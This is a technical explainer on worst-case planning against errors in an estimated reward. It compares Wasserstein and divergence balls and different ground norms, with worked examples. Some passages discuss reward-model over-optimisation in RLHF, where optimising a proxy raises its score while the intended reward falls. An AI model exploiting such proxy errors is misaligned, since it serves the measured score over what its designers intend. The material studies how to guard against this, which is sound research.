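# Divergence and Wasserstein balls around an estimated reward for worst-case planning

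## Why plan against errors in an estimated reward

Worst-case planning is a way of choosing actions when the planner has only an estimate of the reward it should pursue. The planner considers every reward within some distance of the estimate (a ball) and picks the behaviour whose worst score inside the ball is highest, rather than the behaviour that scores best under the estimate alone. The method comes from robust optimisation, a branch of operations research, and researchers now apply it to language models. Most of the difficulty is in choosing how to measure distance, since each measure covers some errors in the estimate and misses others.

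### Policies, occupancy and return

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the planner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on s and a. A reward received t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average discounted total of the rewards the planner receives by following it.

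A policy also has an occupancy measure x, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γ^t · P(the planner is in s and takes a at step t)

Every visit to a pair earns that pair's reward, so the expected return is the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs, or x · r. Here x describes the policy's behaviour and r describes what we want from it. An error in r(s, a) therefore changes the return in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair.

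The occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a convex polytope X, so planning for a reward r is a linear program that maximises r · x over X. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) starts from this linear program. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, and the corners of X correspond to deterministic policies, so a planner that maximises a single reward never needs to hedge by randomising between actions.

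The simplest case has one step. Many methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a language model to people's preferences, treat the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action. The occupancy measure is then the list of response probabilities.

The running example is a single decision with three actions and the reward estimate r̂ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2). A policy with probabilities (π₁, π₂, π₃) has an estimated return of π₁ + 0.8π₂ + 0.2π₃, which is highest at (1, 0, 0). A planner that treats r̂ as exact therefore always takes action 1, and would still do so if the lead over action 2 were 0.002 instead of 0.2.

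### Where the estimate comes from

Sometimes a designer writes the reward down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer has grass and dirt paths in mind and rewards it for reaching a target while keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. The designer never chose a value for lava, so the reward there is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, gathered in the environment the designer had in mind. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava, so the evidence supports both equally.

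Inverse reinforcement learning works from behaviour instead: it infers a reward from demonstrations by someone who is pursuing it more or less well.

For language models the usual evidence is a set of comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model ties these choices to rewards:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The reward model is the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that these probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every reward.

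Under this model, the estimates in the running example correspond to annotators preferring action 1 to action 2 about 55% of the time and to action 3 about 69%. A 55% preference rate is weak evidence that action 1 is better than action 2, because if the two were equally good, action 1 would still win at least 55 of 100 comparisons nearly one time in five.

### Which errors make action 1 a mistake

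The intended reward is r̂ + Δ, where Δ lists the errors. Action 1 is the wrong choice exactly when Δ₂ − Δ₁ exceeds 0.2 or Δ₃ − Δ₁ exceeds 0.8. An estimate that is too high by 5 everywhere does no harm, because it still ranks the actions correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The dangerous errors are those that differ between actions, and the resulting loss varies enormously. The planner loses 0.01 if action 2 is really better by 0.01, but it loses 10.8 if action 1 is the lava, with an intended reward of −10.

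Maximisation makes uneven errors more likely to matter, because an action can have the highest estimate by being good or by being overrated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's illustration, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average.

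Even if its reward disappoints, the action with the highest estimate is still the best bet when all the estimates are equally noisy. The choice can go wrong when the noise differs between actions. Suppose that rewards in the running example typically centre on 0.5, that action 2 has been tried so often that its estimate of 0.8 is practically exact, and that the noise in action 1's estimate varies as much as the rewards themselves do. If the rewards and noise are normally distributed, then on average half of the amount by which action 1's estimate exceeds 0.5 is noise. Action 1's expected reward is therefore 0.75, which makes action 2 the better choice.

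Comparison data can produce this imbalance. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four actions in which a single comparison connects one well-studied pair to the rest. That comparison favours the worse action with probability about 0.27. A planner that uses the maximum-likelihood reward then often picks a bad action, and its expected loss stays above 0.1. A pessimistic planner, which lowers its reward estimates where the data leave them uncertain, has a loss that shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

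### Over-optimisation

In large systems these errors lead to over-optimisation, in which the estimated reward keeps climbing while the intended reward rises, levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

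They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

with α and β depending on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Having chosen this form on data up to n = 1,000, they tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons softened the decline.

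Random noise cannot account for the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of how this can go unnoticed. A model produces three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy gives the rare third response the highest score. It still looks informative on ordinary output, because it ranks the other two responses correctly and the third rarely appears. Fully optimising the proxy makes the model always choose the third response, which lowers average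 acceptability from 0.743 to 0.4.

The problem that Gao and colleagues measured also occurs in newer models. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a small language model against a proxy that agreed with a separate, held-out reward model on 85.7% of pairs. With PPO, a standard training algorithm, the improvement in held-out reward peaked at 1.20, when the proxy's figure was 2.35. With GRPO, a more recent algorithm, it peaked at 1.27, when the proxy's figure was 2.80.

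Collecting more data helps with errors in an estimated reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the gain achievable with M comparisons grows roughly as the square root of log M. They confirmed the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase in data, the square root of log M grows by a factor of only 1.4.

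Optimising an imperfect reward does not always make the intended reward decline. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised imperfect rewards in thousands of small, randomly generated MDPs and saw the intended reward rise and then drop in 19.3% of experiments. A planner that guards against reward errors will often be guarding against a drop that would not have happened, so it matters how much performance it gives up for that protection.

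### The max-min problem

A planner that is uncertain about the reward can maximise its average return over a probability distribution of possible rewards. Return is linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over the distribution equals its return under the average reward. The planner therefore acts as if the average reward were certain to be correct, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead. A Bayesian can fairly answer that if the distribution is right, the planner should maximise average return, and caution only lowers it. Caution is justified only if the distribution is wrong in ways that matter, or if disasters count for more than equally large gains.

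Worst-case planning replaces the single reward with an ambiguity set U, the rewards that the planner treats as possible, and solves

max over x in X of ( min over r in U of x · r )

The inner minimisation holds the policy fixed and finds the reward in U under which that policy does worst, as an adversary would. The outer maximisation then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return. This return is a minimum of linear functions of x, so it is concave in x, and any local maximum of the outer problem is also a global one. The difficulty of the whole calculation depends largely on whether the inner problem can be solved quickly.

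The order of moves changes what a good policy looks like. Randomizing over actions has no advantage against a single reward, but it can help when an adversary must choose a reward from U before the action is drawn. Suppose U contains just two rewards, (0.1, 0.8, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.1, 0.2). Always taking action 1 or always taking action 2 guarantees 0.1, and always taking action 3 guarantees 0.2. Taking action 1 with probability 7/16 and action 2 with probability 9/16 guarantees about 0.49.

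A plain list like this one is the simplest ambiguity set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built theirs by sampling rewards that fitted the designer's choice, and then planned for the worst reward in the sample. The protection therefore depends on which rewards are sampled. Their robot avoided lava much more reliably when the adversary could pick a different sampled reward at every time step than when it had to pick one for the whole route. They suspect this is because a single reward would have had to be suitably bad for every kind of terrain at once. A list also doesn't record how plausible each candidate is. If (−50, 0.8, 0.2) were added, the planner would reject action 1, however little evidence there is for −50.

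A ball defines the set of possible rewards by a rule instead of a list. Its centre is the estimate r̂, its distance determines what counts as a small error, and its radius determines how large an error the planner is prepared for. With a radius of zero, the planner trusts the estimate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, describes such a neighbourhood as the natural hedge when a baseline estimate already exists. The ball can contain rewards or probability distributions over rewards. If it contains distributions, its centre may be a point mass, which puts all its probability on r̂.

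Comparisons don't determine a reward's additive constant, but that constant can change the worst-case choice. When the candidate rewards are r̂ and (0.1, 0.8, 0.2), the cautious choice is action 2. Adding 5 to every entry of the second reward leaves its preferences unchanged, but r̂ then gives the lower return under every policy, so the planner goes back to action 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address this by assigning the same value to some reference behaviour under all candidates. Another approach is to minimise regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best return available under the same reward. A ball around r̂ reduces the problem because a shift of 5 moves a candidate far from the centre, but small shifts remain inside.

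In exchange, the planner gets a guarantee that the policy's true return is at least the max-min value, but only if the intended reward lies in the ball. The ball doesn't change the decision if action 1 ranks first under every reward in it. The smallest error that makes actions 1 and 2 tie lowers action 1's reward by 0.1 and raises action 2's by 0.1. This error has size 0.1 when measured by its largest entry and 0.2 when measured by the sum of its entries' absolute values, so a ball of radius 0.15 contains it under the first distance but not the second.

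## Deciding whether the ball holds rewards or distributions over rewards

A ball of rewards contains every reward vector within a distance δ of the estimate:

{ r : ‖r − r̂‖ ≤ δ }

A ball of distributions contains every probability distribution Q over reward vectors within a given radius of a central distribution P₀. For example, Q might put 96% probability on r̂ and 4% on a reward vector that gives action 1 the low reward of stepping into lava. The adversary picks Q, and the policy's score is its expected return when the reward vector is drawn from Q.

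If the planner maximises expected return and measures distance by Wasserstein, it usually makes no difference whether the ball holds rewards or distributions over rewards. A ball of distributions does seem able to express much more. It lets the planner record how unsure it is about each reward, and it also suits cases with no single right answer. For instance, Wang and colleagues model a population of users who each have their own reward, so they want to estimate a distribution.

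### The mean-reward reduction

Wang and colleagues prove this in two steps. The first is the linearity argument from the previous section, with r̄_Q for the mean reward under Q:

E_Q[x · r] = x · E_Q[r] = x · r̄_Q

A response that half the users rate at 2 and half at −1 is worth the same to the planner as one that everybody rates at 0.5, because only the mean matters. The planner can therefore replace any ball of distributions with the set of their means, whichever distance defines the ball.

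The second step works out what that set is for a Wasserstein ball. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, in a 2024 survey that is also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan pairs each grain's starting point r̃ in P₀ with its destination r in Q, and the Wasserstein distance of order q is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_q(Q, P₀) = min over plans of ( E‖r − r̃‖^q )^(1/q), with q ≥ 1

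The means of the distributions within δ of P₀ turn out to fill the norm ball of radius δ around P₀'s own mean, r̄₀. To see that no mean lies outside it, take any plan:

‖r̄_Q − r̄₀‖ = ‖E[r − r̃]‖ ≤ E‖r − r̃‖ ≤ ( E‖r − r̃‖^q )^(1/q)

The first inequality holds because movements in opposite directions cancel in the mean but still count toward the distance moved. The second holds because q is at least 1. Both apply to the optimal transport plan, so the mean can't move further than the Wasserstein distance.

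Every point in the norm ball is the mean of some distribution in the Wasserstein ball. If a reward vector s is within δ of r̄₀, shifting all of P₀ by s − r̄₀ gives a distribution with mean s. The shift moves all the probability mass the same distance, which is at most δ, so the shifted distribution is in the Wasserstein ball.

If P₀ is a point mass on r̂, the set of means is the ball of rewards defined at the start of this section, so the two problems have the same worst-case values and best policies.

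In the running example, let the ground norm be the sum of absolute errors and let δ be 0.4. The ball of rewards contains (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), which lowers action 1's return to 0.6. It doesn't contain the lava reward (−10, 0.8, 0.2), which is 11 away from r̂. The order-1 Wasserstein ball contains a distribution that gives the lava reward a probability of 0.4/11, or about 3.6%, and r̂ the remaining probability. Action 1's expected return under that distribution is also 0.6. The same radius therefore covers a guaranteed loss of 0.4 and a 3.6% chance of losing 11, which may help a designer judge whether 0.4 is large. With order 2, the lava distribution is about 2.1 from the centre, so it is outside the ball. The worst case stays at 0.6 because the ball still contains the distribution that gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) probability 1.

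Ruan and colleagues reach the matching result for many-step MDPs. For any distribution at the centre of the ball, the worst-case expected return is the return under its mean reward minus a penalty equal to the radius times the dual norm of the occupancy measure, so the distribution's spread and shape have no effect.

### Where the reduction breaks down

The first step of the proof fails if the planner's objective depends on more than the average over draws. Suppose the objective is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β, the average return over the worst fraction β of draws. A designer concerned about the worst-served tenth of users might choose β = 0.1. Kuhn and colleagues show that a Wasserstein ball of order q can then lower the objective by β^(−1/q) times as much as it lowers the mean. For β = 0.1, this factor is 10 when q = 1 and about 3.2 when q = 2, so the order now matters.

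The lava distribution shows where the factor comes from. Its 3.6% of disasters fall entirely within the worst tenth of draws for action 1, and the average return over that tenth is −3. Each member of the ball of rewards is a single certain reward, so action 1's worst CVaR in that ball is still 0.6. The choice of objective also changes the best policy. Against the order-1 ball of radius 0.4, a planner that maximizes the worst-case average return splits evenly between actions 1 and 2 and gets 0.7 in the worst case. A planner that maximizes the worst-case average over the worst tenth of draws splits evenly among all three actions and gets about −0.67. Quantile objectives also depend on more than the mean, and the version that Ruan and colleagues solve requires the centre's covariance.

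The reduction to the mean reward also covers regret if the rival policy must be fixed before the reward is drawn, which is how Wang and colleagues define regret. If the rival policy can depend on the draw, the spread of Q matters again. For example, suppose half the users want only action 1 and half want only action 2. A rival policy that can depend on the user can satisfy everyone, but this can't be determined from the mean reward alone.

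If the reward has limits, shifting the whole of P₀ may push part of it out of range. This is easy to handle around a point mass, because the planner can cut off the part of the norm ball outside the limits. If rewards in the running example can't be negative, action 3's worst case at δ = 0.4 is 0 instead of −0.2.

If the distribution at the centre has some spread and rewards are bounded, the Wasserstein ball may not contain a distribution for every mean in the norm ball. Suppose an action passes or fails a test with equal probability, for a reward of 1 or 0, and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Without those limits, the adversary could lower the mean from 0.5 to 0.3 by shifting the whole distribution down by 0.2, which is a Wasserstein distance of 0.2. With them, the probability at 0 can't move lower, so the adversary has to move the half at 1 down by 0.4. The order-2 distance is then about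 0.28, so an order-2 ball of radius 0.2 contains no distribution with a mean of 0.3. (The order-1 distance is still 0.2.) A planner that uses the norm ball is therefore too cautious in the order-2 case, but its guarantee still holds, because the proof that every distribution in the Wasserstein ball has its mean in the norm ball doesn't depend on the range of rewards.

### What divergences do around a point mass

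Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn P₀ into Q, while an f-divergence compares the probabilities that Q and P₀ give to each reward vector. The f-divergence applies a convex function φ, with φ(1) = 0, to the ratio t of Q's probability to P₀'s, and averages the result under P₀. For KL(Q‖P₀), φ(t) = t log t − t + 1.

This runs into trouble when P₀ is a point mass, since P₀ then gives zero probability to every reward vector except r̂. Any probability that Q puts elsewhere has an infinite ratio, and it costs φ∞ per unit, where φ∞ is the slope that φ approaches at large ratios. If Q keeps probability k on r̂, the divergence is

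D(Q, P₀) = φ(k) + (1 − k) · φ∞

For KL(Q‖P₀), φ∞ is infinite, so Q must keep all its probability on r̂ and the ball is a single point. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) includes a short proof of the general case that if the centre consists of n separate points, a finite KL divergence confines Q to those points. The adversary can reweight them but can't add any. With r̂ as the only point, the planner maximises r̂ for any finite radius. Pearson's chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between the ratio and 1, has the same defect.

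Other divergences have a finite φ∞. The table gives the least probability that Q must keep on r̂, and how much probability the adversary can move elsewhere when ρ is 0.1.

| Distance | Least probability kept on r̂ | Probability freed at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P₀) | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson chi-squared | 1 | 0 |
| KL(P₀‖Q), the arguments reversed | e^(−ρ) | 0.095 |
| Neyman chi-squared, the reverse of Pearson's | 1/(1 + ρ) | 0.091 |
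| Total variation | 1 − ρ | 0.1 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The 2019 review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* says that total variation can both "suppress" and "pop" scenarios, while KL can only suppress them. Popping a scenario means giving it probability when the centre gives it none. When the centre puts all its probability on a single reward, popping other rewards is the only way to change the distribution.

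The freed probability can go anywhere, and this turns out to be as unhelpful as freeing none. Call the freed amount ε. If rewards have no lower limit, the adversary puts ε on a reward vector with arbitrarily low entries, and every policy's worst case is minus infinity. If all rewards share a lower limit L, the adversary puts ε on the vector that equals L everywhere. Every policy earns L/(1 − γ) under that vector, because the entries of every occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ). The worst case is then

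(1 − ε) · x · r̂ + ε · L/(1 − γ)

The second term is the same for every policy and the first is only a rescaling, so the policy that is best under r̂ also has the best worst case. In the running example, which has one step, L = −10 and ε = 0.1 give worst cases of −0.1, −0.28 and −0.82 for the three actions. These are all lower than the estimated rewards, but the planner still takes action 1.

Different lower limits for different actions would change the choice. If action 2's reward can never fall below 0, its worst case rises to 0.72 and it is chosen. But the choice then depends on the limits, because under the divergence, rewards of 0.99 and −10 for action 1 are equally far from the estimate of 1.0. Ruan and colleagues prefer Wasserstein balls for a similar reason: divergence balls don't account for how close reward vectors are to one another, so they may contain distributions that are too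 extreme.

Every member of a reversed-KL ball, and of a total variation ball with a radius below 1, keeps some probability on exactly r̂. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) describes the same feature in KL balls around a set of samples, whose members must give positive probability to every sample. If the intended reward is a single vector that differs from r̂ even slightly, the point mass on it is outside the ball, so the guarantee doesn't apply. These balls suit a planner who believes that the estimate is exactly right with probability 1 − ε and may be anything otherwise. That belief makes sense when someone might have tampered with the reward, but it's odd for a reward fitted to noisy comparisons.

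In practice, the total variation ball may allow even less. Kuhn and colleagues report that most work on it restricts the ball to distributions that put probability only on points where the centre does. Under that restriction, the total variation ball around r̂ also contains only its centre.

### Giving a divergence something to act on

One remedy is to centre the ball on a distribution that already contains some disagreement, instead of on a point mass. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) require this for their KL method in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model outputs one number per response and no measure of uncertainty.

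An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models, and the centre of the ball gives each of them equal probability. A KL ball lets the adversary shift weight towards the members that score a policy low. With K members, moving all the weight to one of them takes a KL divergence of log K, or 1.61 for five members. A radius larger than that has no further effect, because the worst case can't fall below the lowest member's score. If all five members rate action 1 between 0.9 and 1.1 when it is really the lava, increasing the radius won't reveal the mistake.

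An ensemble therefore needs varied data, so that its members disagree where they are wrong. Training them on the same comparisons may not achieve this. Wang and colleagues tried five members built from different base models but trained on the same comparisons. Averaging their scores gave a peak held-out improvement of 0.94, and penalising disagreement gave 1.00, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO on a single proxy. The members were small models, so weaker scores may explain part of the gap. Disagreement is also hard to estimate from only a few members. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from K members at √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. By the same formula, reducing it to 10% would take 201 members.

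**A posterior** is a distribution over rewards that follows from the data and a statistical model. A version that needs little compute treats only the reward model's last layer as uncertain, which gives a normal distribution for each response's reward without training several models. The variance has to be large where the model is wrong, and Hahami and colleagues warn that the usual training data make this harder to achieve, because a comparison that annotators would settle 51% to 49% can get the same label as one they would settle 99% to 1%. They recommend recording annotators' confidence and training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

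**A Gaussian around r̂** can be set by hand. If the errors are independent with standard deviations σᵢ, the cheapest way to shift the mean by Δ has a KL cost of

Σᵢ Δᵢ² / (2σᵢ²)

For expected return, this KL ball is therefore a norm ball stretched in the directions where the designer is unsure. With σ = 1 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2, lowering the mean reward by 0.4 gives a KL divergence of 0.08 for action 1 and 8 for action 2. As the standard deviations shrink to zero, the divergence for any nonzero shift grows to infinity, which matches the point-mass result. The method needs no extra reward models, but someone must supply the σᵢ. If they are guesses, the KL ball offers little beyond a norm ball with guessed weights.

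The other remedy is to keep the single estimate r̂ and measure the divergence between other distributions, such as policies. Standard RLHF does this by penalising the KL divergence between the new policy and a reference policy. Policies spread their probability over many responses, so the divergence is usually finite. Wang and colleagues object that the planner still maximises the same faulty reward estimate, only over a smaller set of policies. The approach also needs a reference policy whose responses resemble those that annotators have compared. The rule about zero probabilities still applies, so the new policy cannot give any response that the reference policy would never give, however good it is.

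A designer can also compare two rewards by the preferences they predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability of preferring one action to another is strictly between 0 and 1, so the KL divergence between the predictions is finite for any two finite rewards. The estimate r̂ predicts that annotators choose action 1 over action 2 about 55% of the time, and (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) predicts about 45%, for a divergence of 0.02 on that pair. The designer has to decide which pairs to count and how heavily, and the ball does not limit the reward of an action that appears in none of them. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so every policy's worst-case return is again minus infinity unless the planner fixes the value of some reference behaviour.

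## Wasserstein balls and the choice of ground norm

Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability moves between reward vectors, and the designer chooses a ground norm to measure that distance. Three common choices are the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute errors; the ℓ2 norm, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares; and the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest absolute error. In the running example, a large enough ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball makes a cautious planner hedge between actions 1 and 2, but an ℓ∞ ball of any radius leaves the planner's choice unchanged.

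### Couplings

A transport plan is formally called a coupling. It is a joint distribution of starting points and destinations in which the starting points follow P₀ and the destinations follow Q. If both distributions have finitely many points, a coupling is a table of non-negative numbers with fixed row and column totals. As Chen and Paschalidis (2020) explain in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, finding the optimal table is then a linear program known as the transportation problem.

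Suppose P₀ gives probability 1/2 to each of A = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and B = (0.4, 0.6, 0.0), and Q gives probability 1/2 to each of C = (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) and D = (0.8, 0.6, 0.0). If a transport plan moves probability t from A to C, then to match these totals it must move 1/2 − t from A to D, 1/2 − t from B to C, and t from B to D. Moving from A to C, or from B to D, changes only action 1's reward, by 0.4. Moving from A to D, or from B to C, changes all three rewards by 0.2 each.

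Under the ℓ1 norm, these moves have lengths 0.4 and 0.6, so the average length is 0.6 − 0.4t. The best plan sets t to 1/2, and the distance is 0.4. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the same moves have lengths 0.4 and 0.2, so the average length is 0.2 + 0.4t. The best plan then sets t to 0, and the distance is 0.2. The choice of norm therefore affects both the distance and which rewards the plan matches. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the usefulness of these methods depends heavily on this choice.

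P₀ and Q have the same mean, (0.7, 0.7, 0.1), so a planner that maximises expected return treats them identically. It uses only the mean rewards in a Wasserstein ball around r̂, which are the vectors r̂ + Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ.

### The dual-norm penalty

Under the reward r̂ + Δ, a policy with occupancy measure x has the return

x · (r̂ + Δ) = x · r̂ + x · Δ

The adversary can't affect the first term, so it makes the second as low as possible. Write Δ as δu, where u has size at most 1. If u is allowed then so is −u, so the lowest value of x · u is minus the highest. The highest value is, by definition, the dual norm of x:

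‖x‖\* = max { x · u : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }

It measures the largest change in return that an error of size 1 can cause. The worst-case return is therefore

x · r̂ − δ‖x‖\*

In a one-step problem, x is the policy π. The maximum in the definition is always attained, so we can write down a worst reward for any policy. The table does this at δ = 0.5 for the policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which has an estimated return of 0.88.

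| Ground norm | Dual norm of π | Worst error | Worst reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest πᵢ | −δ on the most-used action | (0.50, 0.80, 0.20) | 0.53 |
| ℓ2 | √(Σ πᵢ²) | −δπᵢ / √(Σ πⱼ²) on action i | (0.52, 0.66, 0.13) | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞ | Σ πᵢ = 1 | −δ on every action | (0.50, 0.30, −0.30) | 0.38 |

With an ℓ1 norm, a unit of error does the most damage on the action that the policy takes most often, so the adversary puts all the error there. An ℓ2 norm penalizes large errors on one action disproportionately, so the adversary does the most damage by spreading the error in proportion to how often the policy takes each action. An ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest error, so once one reward has fallen by δ, the adversary can lower the others by δ without increasing the norm.

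### The running example at δ = 0.5

The planner now picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. The table compares four policies, including the best one for each of the three norms.

| Policy | Estimated return | Worst case, ℓ1 | Worst case, ℓ2 | Worst case, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| (0.65, 0.35, 0) | 0.93 | 0.61 | **0.56** | 0.43 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.90 | **0.65** | 0.55 | 0.40 |
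| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

There is a quick way to find these solutions. Because the set of policies and the ball are both convex, the best worst-case return stays the same if the adversary has to choose first. An adversary that goes first wants to make the best available action as poor as possible, so it cuts the highest estimates down to a common level v. It can afford the level at which the cuts have total size δ:

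- ℓ1: (1.0 − v) + (0.8 − v) = 0.5, so v = 0.65
- ℓ2: (1.0 − v)² + (0.8 − v)² = 0.25, so v ≈ 0.56
- ℓ∞: 1.0 − v = 0.5, so v = 0.5

These levels are the planner's guaranteed returns, and the shape of the worst-case error determines the policies. Under ℓ2, the error cuts each reward in proportion to the policy's probability of collecting it. The cuts are 0.44 and 0.24, so the probabilities are about 0.65 and 0.35. Under ℓ1, the two probabilities must be equal, because otherwise the adversary would put its whole budget on the reward with the higher probability.

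In the general ℓ1 solution, the planner divides its probability equally among the k actions with the highest estimates, and chooses k to maximise (Sₖ − δ)/k, where Sₖ is the sum of those estimates. Here it takes action 1 alone up to δ = 0.2, splits between two actions up to δ = 1.4, and splits among all three beyond that.

The size of an action's lead stops mattering once the action is among the top k. At δ = 0.5, the planner gives actions 1 and 2 equal probability even though action 1 has the higher estimated reward. Wang and colleagues criticise protecting worst-case value because it can ignore the estimate's ranking. When they tried it on their language model, the improvement in held-out reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO without protection.

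As the radius grows, both the ℓ1 and ℓ2 planners move towards choosing uniformly at random. The 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes the same result in finance, where an investor who is extremely unsure about returns should divide the money equally among all assets. Equal division can be sensible for a portfolio, but a language model that chose uniformly among all possible strings of text would almost always produce gibberish. A large ball is useful only if someone has first limited the choice to reasonable responses.

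### Which errors each norm covers

An ℓ1 ball suits a planner who fears that one response is badly overrated. Suppose that a prompt has 1,000 acceptable responses, one with an estimated reward of 1.0 and the others with 0.8. At δ = 0.5, always giving the top response guarantees an expected reward of only 0.5, while choosing uniformly guarantees 0.7997. Choosing uniformly lowers the estimated return by about 0.2 but removes nearly all the exposure to a single bad estimate.

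The ℓ2 norm allows moderate errors on several actions at once, and the ℓ∞ norm allows an error of δ on all of them. At the same radius, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so the guaranteed return in the running example falls from 0.65 with ℓ1 to 0.56 with ℓ2 and 0.50 with ℓ∞.

The gap widens with the number of actions, so a radius that suits one norm may be useless for another. At δ = 0.5, the penalty for a policy that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 responses is 0.0005 under ℓ1, 0.016 under ℓ2 and 0.5 under ℓ∞. An ℓ1 radius taken from a problem with three actions and applied to a language model will give almost no protection until the model puts most of its probability on a few responses.

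### Why the ℓ∞ ball has no effect

Although the ℓ∞ ball is the largest, a planner that maximizes its worst-case value over that ball chooses the same policy as it would with no ball. A policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the ball lowers every policy's value by the same amount, which is δ in a one-step problem and δ/(1 − γ) in a many-step problem. Subtracting the same number from every value leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

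This happens because the adversary prefers to lower every reward by δ, which reduces the return the most but is harmless because it leaves the actions in the same order. The ball also contains harmful errors, such as the reward (0.5, 1.3, 0.2) at δ = 0.5, under which action 1 is worth 0.8 less than action 2. Action 1 still earns 0.5, the same as when all the rewards fall together, so the worst-case value doesn't reflect the mistake of choosing it. A planner that limits regret would account for the 0.8 difference.

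The result depends on giving every action the same margin of error. If action i's reward can be wrong by up to δwᵢ, the penalty is δ Σ wᵢπᵢ, and the planner maximises the lowered rewards r̂ᵢ − δwᵢ. With δ = 0.5 and weights w = (1, 0.2, 1), the lowered rewards are 0.5, 0.7 and −0.3, so the planner takes action 2. It still has no reason to randomise, because the penalty is linear in the policy. This is the familiar method of ranking actions by the lower end of their error bars, so the designer needs to know which actions have longer error bars.

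### Errors that occur together

An error bar for each action doesn't show whether the errors are related. If actions 1 and 2 are both long answers and the reward model overrates length, hedging between them gives little protection. A Mahalanobis norm handles this with a covariance matrix Σ for the errors:

‖Δ‖ = √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ), with dual norm ‖π‖\* = √(πᵀ Σ π)

The dual norm is the standard deviation of the policy's return due to reward errors, so the planner subtracts δ standard deviations from its estimate of that return. The worst error is −δΣπ/√(πᵀΣπ). If the policy always takes action 1, this error lowers the rewards of other actions in proportion to their covariance with action 1.

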